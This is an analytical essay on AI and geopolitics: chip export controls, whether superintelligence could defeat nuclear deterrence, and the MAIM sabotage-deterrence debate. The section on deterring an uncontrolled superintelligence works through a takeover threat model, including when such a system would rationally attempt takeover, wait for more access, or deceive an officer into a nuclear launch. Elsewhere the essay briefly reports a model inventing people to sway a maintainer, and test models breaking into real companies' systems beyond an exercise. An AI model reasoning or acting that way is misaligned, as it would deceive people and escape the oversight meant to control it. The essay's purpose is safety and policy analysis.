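The controls might matter more once AI does most AI research. A rival can copy a method or steal a model, but it still needs chips to run copies of the model as researchers. With a tenth as many chips, it could run about a tenth as many copies. If the speed of research grows with the square root of research effort (λ = 0.5), its research would go about a third as fast. This is a reason to keep the controls even if they have done little so far to hold back individual Chinese models.

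### Time for caution and the number of developers

Chip export controls can give the leading country time to be careful, but they don't give Anthropic extra time in its race with OpenAI, because both can buy as many chips as they can afford. Controls would help much more if Congress also passed a law that slowed all American developers together. Such a law would be easier to pass if China were well behind, so controls might still help prepare for it.

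Controls could also limit the number of companies able to build superintelligence. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2013 model of competing teams, if no team knows how capable it or its rivals are and enmity is at its maximum of 1, the risk of disaster is 60 per cent with five teams and 50 per cent with four. But if excluding one of five teams raised enmity from 0.8 to 1, the risk would stay at 50 per cent.

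So far the controls have not excluded many teams. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and Tencent are all still developing models. But the controls may have preserved a supply chain in which a few companies outside China make nearly all of the best chips, which would make it easier to check compliance with a future agreement on AI.

### Whether controls push China to make its own chips

Chips that Huawei designs and a Chinese factory makes would be harder for outsiders to count or track. If export controls speed up Chinese production, they could therefore make a later limit harder to enforce. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Nvidia has made a related argument to Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, telling them that selling China less powerful chips keeps it from developing alternatives.

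The H200 episode partly tested Nvidia's argument, and the result went against it. When the United States offered better chips than China could make, Beijing refused most of them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry. Astral Codex Ten had made a similar prediction, that China would never give up on making chips and would use American ones while developing its own.

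The test came late, however. By 2026 China had watched the US keep changing its chip policy for more than three years, and having been cut off once, it had good reason not to depend on American chips again. The controls probably did strengthen China's determination to make its own chips, as the growth of its chip programme since 2022 suggests, but that doesn't mean lifting them now would reverse this.

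Huawei was expected to produce only 1 or 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. For the next few years, controls probably keep more compute out of China than they prompt China to make. That could change in the 2030s if Chinese factories catch up, so the safety case for controls is much stronger if superintelligence is likely to arrive before they do.

### Whether scarcity teaches China to need fewer chips

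Critics also argue that scarcity forces Chinese researchers to find more efficient methods, which then spread everywhere and make compute a weaker means of control. They usually cite DeepSeek's success with the weakened H800. Astral Codex Ten replies that researchers in both countries already work as hard as they can on efficiency, since every company wants more from its chips, and that Chinese models are no more efficient once all their chips are counted. Signs that newer Chinese models were trained on Blackwell chips support this reply. Astral Codex Ten also points out that if scarcity made developers stronger, expensive safety rules would strengthen American developers too, which few opponents of chip controls believe.

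More efficient methods limit what controls can achieve, wherever those methods are developed. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A developer with a tenth of the chips would then reach that capability about two years late. Controls can therefore delay a dangerous capability, but the rest of the world would need to be prepared by the time China reaches it.

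### Cooperation on safety

The Cairo Review claims that American policy has blocked progress towards an international system for AI safety. Beijing resents the controls, and denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains when Congress moved to add them to the defence bill in July 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Export controls have not stopped China from joining international talks on AI. It signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after the United States tightened the controls in October 2023, and all the later talks and summits on AI took place with controls in force. None of these meetings led to limits on the development of superintelligence. They might have achieved more without the controls, though the governments also disagreed about much besides chips.

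Washington has also used the controls in trade bargaining. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) postponed a rule covering affiliates of blacklisted companies soon after Trump and Xi met in Busan. This could encourage Chinese officials to see the controls as economic pressure and to doubt American claims that they are for safety. But if Washington is willing to trade them for commercial concessions, it could in principle trade them for safety commitments too.

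### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan, where TSMC has its most advanced factories, as its own territory. Before the controls, Chinese AI companies depended on those factories almost as much as American companies did. Now a war or blockade that stopped production would hurt American AI companies far more than Chinese ones. The Cairo Review warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not.

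Controls do make Taiwan's chip factories less valuable to China, but the timing in this scenario is doubtful. A company close to AGI would already have its chips installed in data centres, and a blockade of Taiwan would not switch them off. A blockade would work better several years earlier, when Beijing would be less sure that AGI was coming. China would probably not gain working factories either, because they need foreign machines, parts and engineers. Its claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI industry, so chips are at most one consideration among many. Even so, a small increase in the chance of war between nuclear powers would be a serious harm, and people who argue for controls rarely take it into account.

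### What the loosening shows

The Trump administration has loosened the controls several times, sometimes perhaps by accident. When it stopped enforcing a Biden rule in May 2025, it appeared to let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries buy advanced chips without a licence. The Commerce Department closed this loophole a year later, and it is unclear how many chips were sold through it, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The H200 approvals were deliberate. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed them up (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

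When Trump postponed the voluntary testing scheme in May 2026 to protect America's lead, his administration had already approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers. Even with Beijing limiting deliveries, those sales were likely to reduce America's lead much more than the testing scheme would have. A government that believed superintelligence was at stake would be unlikely to act this way.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the concerns behind it. It also formally ends a Biden rule, never enforced, that would have restricted exports of some models' weights. Someone who feared a rival getting superintelligence would want to control model weights at least as tightly as chips.

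The administration does not have a single view, though. Caputo and Curi's unnamed sources say that Trump approved action against suspected smuggling in May, August and November, and that Lutnick stalled it each time while Bessent and others pressed him to act. A Commerce Department spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. But the department's own Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule, which suggests that they no longer trusted the Commerce Department to do it. Some of these officials may well think superintelligence is at stake, but American policy as a whole has not consistently reflected that belief.

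### Chip policy and the four claims

People who think keeping control of AI matters more than which country leads still need a policy on how many chips AI companies can have. The Cairo Review objects to export controls on the grounds that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little connection to the army. That is a fair criticism of controls justified by military use, but civilian companies are also the ones most likely to build a superintelligence and lose control of it.

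The attention claim fits better, because officials designed the controls around weapons and American leadership and then spent much of 2026 arguing about Nvidia's sales. But the controls take very little money or staff away from safety work, so this is better evidence that officials had the wrong danger in mind than that they neglected safety for the sake of chips.

Whether chip controls increase the risk depends on government choices that could still change. The controls are most likely to reduce it if Washington enforces them well, uses the time they provide to make American developers more careful, and keeps talking to China. Washington has begun to enforce them well and has held some talks with China. If it doesn't also make developers more careful, the controls mostly give American companies more room to race one another.

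The claim that rivalry with China is a pretext for opposing AI regulation does not fit chip controls, which are themselves regulation. It is stronger against politicians who want to sell chips to China but also cite China as a reason to reject safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's main example is David Sacks, who opposed both chip controls and safety regulation. Sacks defines winning as market share, which makes his position consistent. But losing would then mean losing customers, which is a much weaker reason to risk losing control of superintelligence.

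## Whether superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence

Chip controls matter much more if a lead in AI could let one country overpower all the others. But the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so neither could overpower the other without a way to avoid nuclear retaliation. Many people who want their side to win the race think superintelligence might provide one.

### How a weaker country resists a stronger one

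A country has a second-strike capability if, after an attack, it would still have enough nuclear weapons to destroy the attacker's cities. The United States spreads its weapons among silos, bombers and submarines to preserve this capability. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also move missiles on trucks. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) credit the fear of a second strike with helping to prevent total war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

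The political scientist James Fearon argues in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues that nuclear deterrence would survive even superintelligence. He starts with North Korea, whose population is 7 per cent of the United States' and 2 per cent of China's. Before nuclear weapons, a country this small would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Now nobody can safely invade North Korea, because it could destroy some of the invader's cities before it fell. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea give up its own.

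Fearon says nuclear weapons turned conflict between major powers from a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, into an auction, in which countries bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak country can outbid a strong one if it cares more about the outcome. Kim Jong Un, for example, probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him. By the same reasoning, the United States still could not safely conquer China even if AI made the American economy many times larger than China's.

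### How superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power

In a March 2026 interview on the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways to take away a rival's second strike:

- destroy all its nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike"
- disable the command and communication systems that leaders use to order a launch
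- build a missile shield good enough to stop whatever survives.

AI could help with all three. Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and they make so little noise that they sometimes collide with each other. An AI system might combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. It could also search satellite images for missile trucks much faster than human analysts, break into command networks, and tell real warheads from decoys during a flight of less than 30 minutes. Amodei adds that it might manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches.

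In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, giving navies a century of progress by 2040. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines went on its first patrol, detection technology would already be 50 years ahead of what anyone had expected by the end of that submarine's life. This is a thought experiment rather than a forecast, but it shows why the survival of today's submarines is poor evidence that future ones will survive.

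### Fearon's countermeasures

Fearon replies that the threatened country would respond, and that it has many options even without advanced AI. It could start by air-gapping its nuclear command systems, which means disconnecting them from every outside network. Armed forces already do this to a significant degree. Some orders still have to travel by radio, for example to submarines, and for these he suggests strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes. If a code is truly random, has the same length as the message, and is used only once, no computer can work out the message, because every possible message of that length fits equally well. An enemy could still jam the signal or steal the codes.

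Killing a country's leaders or cutting off their communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which may tell commanders to fire if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

Randomness also limits what any intelligence can predict. If armed forces chose the routes of missile trucks by flipping coins in private, a superintelligence could not know the routes in advance. It might still see the trucks once they had moved, but it would have to keep looking for them.

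The attacker then has to find and destroy everything at about the same time. Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and an attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that at least one of 10 survives | Chance that at least one of 100 survives |
|---|---|---|
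| 95% | 40% | 99% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% |

A missile shield would help against weapons that survived a first strike, but one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. A shield that stopped 90 per cent of those 200 would let 20 through.

In practice, failures would be correlated, since one convincing type of decoy could save many launchers at once. The attacker could not find out beforehand whether decoys would work, because nobody can rehearse a splendid first strike against the real target. Even a trial intrusion into a rival's command network could look like the start of a war. A superintelligence might tell a president that an attack had a 99.9 per cent chance of success, but Fearon points out that the estimate would not be based on real test data. A president who relied on it would risk losing several cities.

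A perfect missile shield would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered underwater drone. A country could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance, perhaps along the same routes as illegal drugs. Fearon's only answer to the objection that AI might detect every such attempt is that this "would really be something". Smuggled weapons would probably work as a deterrent, but they would also be very dangerous in peacetime, because somebody could steal one or set it off by accident.

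### Why more sensors may not find everything

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, doubts that any computer could combine sensor data well enough for a splendid first strike, one that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate. Lin (2025) explains Geist's two reasons in a review of his 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. First, the data may be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information. Second, to decide which data to ignore, a computer needs a theory of how the data might be misleading, and it can't safely derive that theory from the same data.

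Geist's other reason is that combining data can take an impossible amount of computing, even though more data can rule out wrong answers. If two sensors each detect 20 objects, a computer has to work out which of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair the detections is right. A third sensor with 20 detections raises the number of combinations to about 6 × 10³⁶. A computer can find the best match for two sensors without trying every pairing, but for three or more, no known method is fast in every case.

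Lin notes that this argument concerns the worst possible cases, that real battlefields may be easier, and that a computer can often find a nearly correct answer quickly. A nearly correct answer is much less useful for a splendid first strike than for an ordinary battle, since an attacker who finds 95 per cent of the launchers has still failed. But a country with only ten submarines may not present a hard enough problem for Geist's argument to apply.

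A country hiding its weapons can deliberately make them harder to find. It knows its own forces better than the attacker does and can test decoys against its own sensors. Geist expects AI to be most useful for this kind of deception. In another review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz (2025) counts Geist's "fog-of-war machines", systems for confusing the enemy, among the book's most inventive ideas.

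### Whether countermeasures would keep up

Countermeasures have worked until now partly because they are cheaper than the weapons they defeat. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could reverse this. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. A country that relies on a shield must then spend ten times as much as its rival. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the other country still paid $1 million for a missile, the shield would cost less than the missiles it stops. The country ahead in AI could also afford large fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to follow submarines. Pimpale thinks this could happen by the mid-2030s, even without any progress in robotics.

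The example works only if costs fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale predicts only about a tenfold fall, which would make the two weapons equally expensive. Even a tenfold fall looks ambitious. At the two rocket companies whose accounts the article examines, research, administration and sales make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of this for nothing, costs would still be between a third and a half of what they are now. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production. There is some room for this, since a star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000 even though its components may cost only a few thousand.

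Still, the objection does not depend on the exact numbers. Fearon assumes that a country that falls behind can afford countermeasures and build them in time, but a large enough lead could make both doubtful. Winter-Levy says the danger depends on whether AI gives one country new abilities faster than its rivals can adapt. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines quite well, perhaps because the Soviet Union was slow to respond. At the pace Aschenbrenner imagines, a country that took two years to respond would face 20 years' worth of advances in weapons.

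A rival might not notice a sudden improvement in how the United States analysed data it already had, though it would notice thousands of new satellites. But some of the best countermeasures are crude and quick, such as hanging nets over roads, building fake missile trucks, or playing recordings of submarines underwater.

Strategists also disagree about how complete a first strike has to be. Under the classic theory of deterrence, destroying 90 per cent of a rival's weapons achieves nothing, because the other 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. But the United States has long prepared to limit the damage from a nuclear war, on the view that losing two cities is much better than losing 20. A president who thought superintelligence could reduce the losses that far might make bolder threats in a crisis. Superintelligence could therefore shift power between nuclear states without making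 any of them safe from retaliation. However, a government that gains such an advantage will not necessarily act on it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not use them to dominate the Soviet Union.

### Persuasion and subversion

An air gap can keep an attacker out of a computer network, but the attacker can still phone an officer at home. Fearon says he is "not sure what could be done" if superintelligence could brainwash or blackmail the people who run a country's nuclear weapons, or its leaders. He considers near-universal mind control fanciful, and expects AI propaganda to make people more divided and suspicious rather than loyal to whoever controls the AI.

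He may be dismissing too much. Bribery, blackmail, forged orders and false friendships fall well short of mind control, but they already work on some people. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 failed to sway a software maintainer using people it had invented, but a superintelligence could try to sway many more people and would know much more about each of them. However, to prevent retaliation it would have to stop nearly everyone who could launch a weapon, without any of them raising the alarm, so the figures for 100 launchers apply to people too.

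Amodei also suggests that a country could take over another through AI surveillance and propaganda alone, without ever creating a clear moment for a nuclear response. This is harder to answer, because nuclear threats work well against invasions, which everyone can see. A government that gradually filled with people under foreign influence would have no obvious reason to fire. Fearon himself worries less about a splendid first strike than about mass subversion and AI helping individuals to make biological weapons, two threats against which nuclear weapons would be little use.

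### What this does to the case for racing

If Fearon is right, reaching superintelligence first is worth less, so there is less reason to run risks to get there. As in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a smaller prize would make mutual restraint easier. Being second would also be less frightening, because a Chinese lead could not give Beijing power over the American government as long as American submarines could still retaliate.

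Even if nuclear deterrence held, the country leading in AI could dominate countries that had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally. It might also win limited conflicts in which neither side cared enough to risk its cities. Fearon accepts that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Nuclear weapons also would not protect people whose own government used AI to rule them.

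Advocates of racing can reply that superintelligence might get around every countermeasure, including in ways nobody has thought of. Fearon answers that if superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow, racing to build it would make even less sense, because nobody could safely trust their own government with such power. He argues that the only rational policy would then be to stop everyone from building it.

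So the military case for racing is strongest if AI can become powerful enough to disarm a nuclear state while remaining under its owners' control. Each effective countermeasure makes it less likely that a country could gain a decisive advantage before losing control of its AI, because disarming a nuclear state would then require a more capable AI, which would probably be harder to control.

### Deterring a superintelligence that nobody controls

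Fearon writes about AI controlled by states, and says he has no considered view on artificial agents that threaten security independently of any state. Rendall and colleagues think this possibility changes the question of who would dominate the world, because a superintelligence that escaped control might itself end up in charge.

Some of his limits would still apply to an uncontrolled superintelligence, which could not break the laws of physics or predict a private coin flip, and would need electricity and chips. But his main argument against a splendid first strike depends on the attacker having cities that it cannot bear to lose, and an uncontrolled system has none. If it destroyed 90 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons and the rest destroyed Chicago and Shanghai, it might still achieve what it wanted.

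The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that Cold War ideas about deterrence will remain useful for thinking about AI if people apply them carefully. Those ideas suggest that threatening punishment deters an opponent only if it has something to lose, believes the threat is real, and expects to avoid punishment if it complies.

A superintelligence might well have something to lose, since almost any goal would give it a reason to avoid being switched off. But threatening to switch it off works badly if it expects to be switched off even when it behaves well. Suppose, for illustration, that it values a successful takeover at 100, its present position at 20 and being switched off at 0. If a failed takeover means being switched off, it should hold back when its chance of success is below 20 per cent. But if it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that people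 will soon switch it off and replace it anyway, holding back is worth only 10, and it should attempt a takeover at any chance above 10 per cent.

The threat of a nuclear attack would do little to deter a superintelligent system that already expects to be switched off if it fails, because an attack would not make failure any worse. An attack might make failure more likely if bombing were the only way left to stop computers that people could no longer switch off. Even then, a system with copies in 50 data centres would lose little if one were destroyed.

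It is also unclear who could make the nuclear threat credible. The government of the country hosting the data centre would have to bomb its own territory. A foreign government would have to attack another nuclear power and risk retaliation from people who had also lost control of the system. A superintelligence could work out that both governments would have strong reasons not to strike. A threat to cut the electricity is much more believable because carrying it out would do less harm, but only while people know where the copies of the system are and still control the power supply.

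A system that is too weak to take over now could also wait. As people gave it more work, more access and eventually robots, its chance of success would rise and it would become harder to shut down. Threats might therefore delay a takeover without preventing it. Deterrence by denial, or making the attempt likely to fail, looks more promising. People could keep AI away from weapons, guard the computers it runs on, and keep their power switches off any network. But these are mostly ordinary measures for keeping AI under control, and countries would have to take them before the system became superintelligent.

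Some countermeasures that protect nuclear deterrence between countries would increase the risk from an uncontrolled AI. A government that feared losing its command network might let junior officers order a launch, or automate retaliation as the Soviet Union did. An uncontrolled AI could then start a nuclear war without seizing any weapons, by deceiving one frightened officer or one automated system with false evidence of an attack. Air-gapping is better because it helps against both a rival state and an uncontrolled AI.

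### Whether a faster race would be safer

Even if no country could disarm another, leaders might not know this. Rendall and colleagues warn that unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. Sarah Kreps worries more about such uncertainty than about speed, and argues that a fast, open race to AGI would be safer than a long, secretive one.

Kreps's argument starts from the security dilemma. When a country cannot tell whether its rival's new technology is for defence or attack, it assumes the worst and builds up its own forces, and the rival then does the same. The United States and the Soviet Union went through this from 1945 to 1962, with crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AI makes the problem worse because governments can't count algorithms the way they count missiles. In her argument, reaching AGI earlier would shorten this uncertain period.

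She also expects AGI to help governments understand each other. It could simulate how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions and warn leaders about consequences they had missed. Countries would keep their own systems but agree on how to test them and present the results. If both sides' simulations gave similar warnings, the governments might avoid some crises that begin with a misunderstanding.

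Most of these benefits come from openness rather than speed, as Kreps partly acknowledges. She assumes that governments can see roughly how capable each other's AI is. She also accepts that a country that reveals its progress while its rival conceals its own could fall behind, which makes openness a prisoner's dilemma. A race gives each side a stronger reason to hide its progress.

Nuclear deterrence also depends on concealment. CSIS, an American think tank, points out that the United States, Russia and China all rely on hiding a large part of their arsenals. It would probably be safer if Washington and Beijing knew more about each other's intentions, but much more dangerous if each knew exactly where the other's submarines were. AI that was good enough to reveal intentions might also be able to locate submarines.

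Miles Brundage considers speed itself a danger. He warns of a "flash war", named after the 2010 stock market "flash crash", in which automated military systems respond to one another faster than people can understand what is happening. A hotline would be too slow to stop it. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to build contacts between their armed forces. Brundage fears that with AI the strategic situation could change completely within weeks or months. He adds that AI systems may not be deterred from escalating a conflict the way people are.

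Kreps and Brundage also make different assumptions about controlling AI. Kreps discusses AI that gives wrong answers and proposes agreed procedures for handling them, but she mostly treats AGI as a forecasting tool that governments can use. Brundage thinks developers do not yet know how to control advanced AI reliably. If he is right, reaching AGI sooner would shorten the period of uncertainty about rivals but also leave less time to learn how to control it.

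The case for racing also depends on how soon AGI arrives. In 2025 Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. A long period of suspicion between nuclear powers is a serious worry if AGI is decades away. But if it is only a year or two away, that period will be short even if nobody races, and racing would shorten it very little.

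## Sabotage, preventive attack and the stability of a race

A government that fears a rival's superintelligence could try to stop the rival's project before finding out whether its own nuclear weapons would still protect it. Strategists call this a preventive attack, and it is one way an AI race could turn into a war. But some strategists think the threat of such attacks could stop countries from racing at all, in which case the rivalry might help to prevent loss of control over AI.

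### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version of this idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Their argument goes as follows:

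1. If one state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, it could dominate all the others. If it loses control, everyone is in danger.
2. Either way, other states' survival is at stake, so they would rather disrupt the project than let it finish.
3. They could do so, because leading AI projects depend on huge data centres, a few chip suppliers and companies with weak security.
4. Each state expects this, so none tries to build superintelligence alone.

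The argument does not depend on who is right about alignment. A Chinese official who expected Americans to keep control of a superintelligence would want to stop the project for fear of American domination, and one who expected them to lose control would want to stop it for fear for everyone's lives.

The name recalls mutually assured destruction. Under MAIM, however, a state acts before its rival finishes its AI project, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare such action to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM will hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

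MAIM is partly a prediction and partly advice. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to threaten each other's AI projects whatever anyone recommends, and they want to make those threats less dangerous. They advise states to discuss what would provoke them, try minor disruption before anything worse, allow inspections, and avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals think they are preparing to seek dominance.

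For a threat of sabotage to deter anyone, several things have to be true:

- Each state can see what its rival is building.
- Both recognise the red line, meaning the act that would bring sabotage.
- Sabotage would do enough damage to make the project not worth attempting.
- The rival believes that the threat is serious.
- A small attack would not grow into a war.

### Seeing a bid for superintelligence in time

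Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power and give off so much heat. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies will readily spy on a rival's AI companies. But a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what the models inside can do. David Abecassis points out in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and that a model can improve considerably after its main training. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants a halt to the development of superintelligence.) A foreign government faces the same uncertainty, with less access to the models.

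Events in 2026 support Abecassis. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could say only that the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. A spy might see documents that Anthropic would not show METR, but would still have to interpret them.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish an act it cannot detect, and detecting the act requires inspections. Even without inspections, ordinary spying might be good enough to enforce a very crude red line, and talks about inspections could start from there.

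Hendrycks and his co-authors propose an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human researchers involved, as the red line. A company would cross it by running thousands of AI systems that designed their own successors, but not by having AI do most of the work while people chose the experiments. But a company could move from the second arrangement to the first in small steps. If AI did 60 per cent of its research in spring, 75 per cent in autumn and 90 per cent a year later, no single step would seem worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare this unfavourably with nuclear deterrence, where the launch of hundreds of missiles would be unmistakable.

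Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but would probably take more risks if it knew that nobody would shoot.

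Both are good examples of vague threats that work, but the forbidden acts are easy to recognise. A government knows when it has blacked out a foreign city or sent a jet across a border. But an American company might automate a little more of its research without knowing that Beijing considered this grounds for attack. Vagueness may make both sides more careful, but it also raises the chance that one will attack over something the other thought was harmless.

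The red line also has to leave time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from full automation of research to superintelligence at months to years. Abecassis takes seriously the possibility of days or weeks, and would rather draw the line much earlier, at making the most advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Outsiders can see both much more easily than the automation of research. But a line drawn there would stop all advanced AI, including models people want for medicine or business. In 2023 MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar, an international moratorium that its members would enforce with air strikes on data centres if necessary. He wanted states to agree first, whereas under MAIM they could make threats before any agreement.

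### Whether sabotage would do enough damage

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, published a critique of MAIM within weeks of its appearance. Mazarr later summarised the critique in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* as arguing that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis thinks sabotage would usually delay a project rather than end it. He notes that Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued, but more slowly.

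A delay might be enough for some purposes. If China's best models are three to six months behind, delaying American companies by six months would wipe out the American lead. If each side delayed the other equally, the gap would stay the same, but the world would have longer to work on alignment. Researchers would probably find it harder to share results, though, while each government was looking for saboteurs.

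Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raise a more basic problem. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence is worth 100 to a government and the project costs 10. If the government risks only its investment, it should go ahead unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 90 per cent. The table shows how this changes if sabotage comes with further punishment equivalent to a loss of 200, or if the government believes it has a 20 per cent chance of losing control and that this would be three times as bad as success would be good.

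| What the government expects | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| To lose only the project | 90% |
| To suffer further punishment as well | 30% |
| To risk losing control, with no further punishment | 50% |
| To risk losing control and suffer further punishment | 5% |

Adding a punishment makes the threat much stronger, as Abecassis also argues, but it means attacking targets other than AI projects, which is much closer to ordinary war. Fear of losing control of AI strengthens the threat without more violence. MAIM should therefore work best against governments that already take loss of control seriously, which are the ones that least need deterring.

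Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a government determined to race. That government would have to divert money from research to protecting its project, and it might choose less alarming methods to avoid an attack. If it refused inspections and kept going after several warnings, other states would at least know its intentions. This is a reasonable defence, but it describes a slower race rather than the restraint in the original argument.

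### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

China would have to risk war with a nuclear power to stop an American project. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States, in its 2018 nuclear policy review, said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They would have even less reason to attack if, like Fearon, they expected their nuclear forces to protect them from a country with superintelligence. American leaders might also think that a Chinese threat to attack was a bluff.

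Current norms also weaken the threat, because almost everyone regards training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as security officials learn what superintelligence could do, and note that mutually assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject the RAND critics' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", because they see the bid for total dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defence. Both governments could make that argument about each other at the same time.

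Wildeford and Delaney also worry that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need the victim to know, because the prospect of sabotage can deter a state regardless of who would carry it out. That is true of deterrence, but avoiding an accidental war still depends on knowing who attacked. In the 2026 test incidents, AI models broke into real companies' systems although nobody had told them to leave the exercise. If a model did the same to a Chinese AI laboratory, Beijing could easily mistake it for deliberate American sabotage and respond.

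The RAND critics most fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so anxiously that a false alarm leads to an attack. Mazarr says that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace lasted because neither side could gain by striking first, but MAIM makes striking first the normal way to keep the peace.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, with or without MAIM. A country like Russia, which has a weak AI industry and little hope of catching up, might start an outright war if it had no lesser way to slow its rivals. They are right that refusing to discuss sabotage would not remove the temptation, but publicly adopting MAIM would encourage armed forces to plan these attacks and governments to leave their own AI projects exposed to them.

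Leaving AI companies open to sabotage also makes their models easier to steal. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want these companies to reach the highest level of security, so that rival governments can still see what they are doing and disrupt it. Even if a company could keep out criminals and terrorists while staying open to a great power's spies, spies who can watch a model can often steal it too, and a copy in a less careful country is a new source of risk.

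### How likely the standoff is

Delaney has also estimated how likely MAIM is to happen, in a version where the United States leads and China does the sabotage:

- There is a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.
- If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months.
- If they do, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

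These multiply to about 25 per cent, which Delaney treats as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But by his definitions, the chance of a six-month delay is 42 per cent (0.7 × 0.6), and 25 per cent is the chance that this delay happens and the United States then backs down. In the other 17 per cent, the United States suffers serious attacks and does not back down, and some of those cases would probably end in war. His figures also leave out the best outcome for MAIM, in which the threat works without anyone having to attack.

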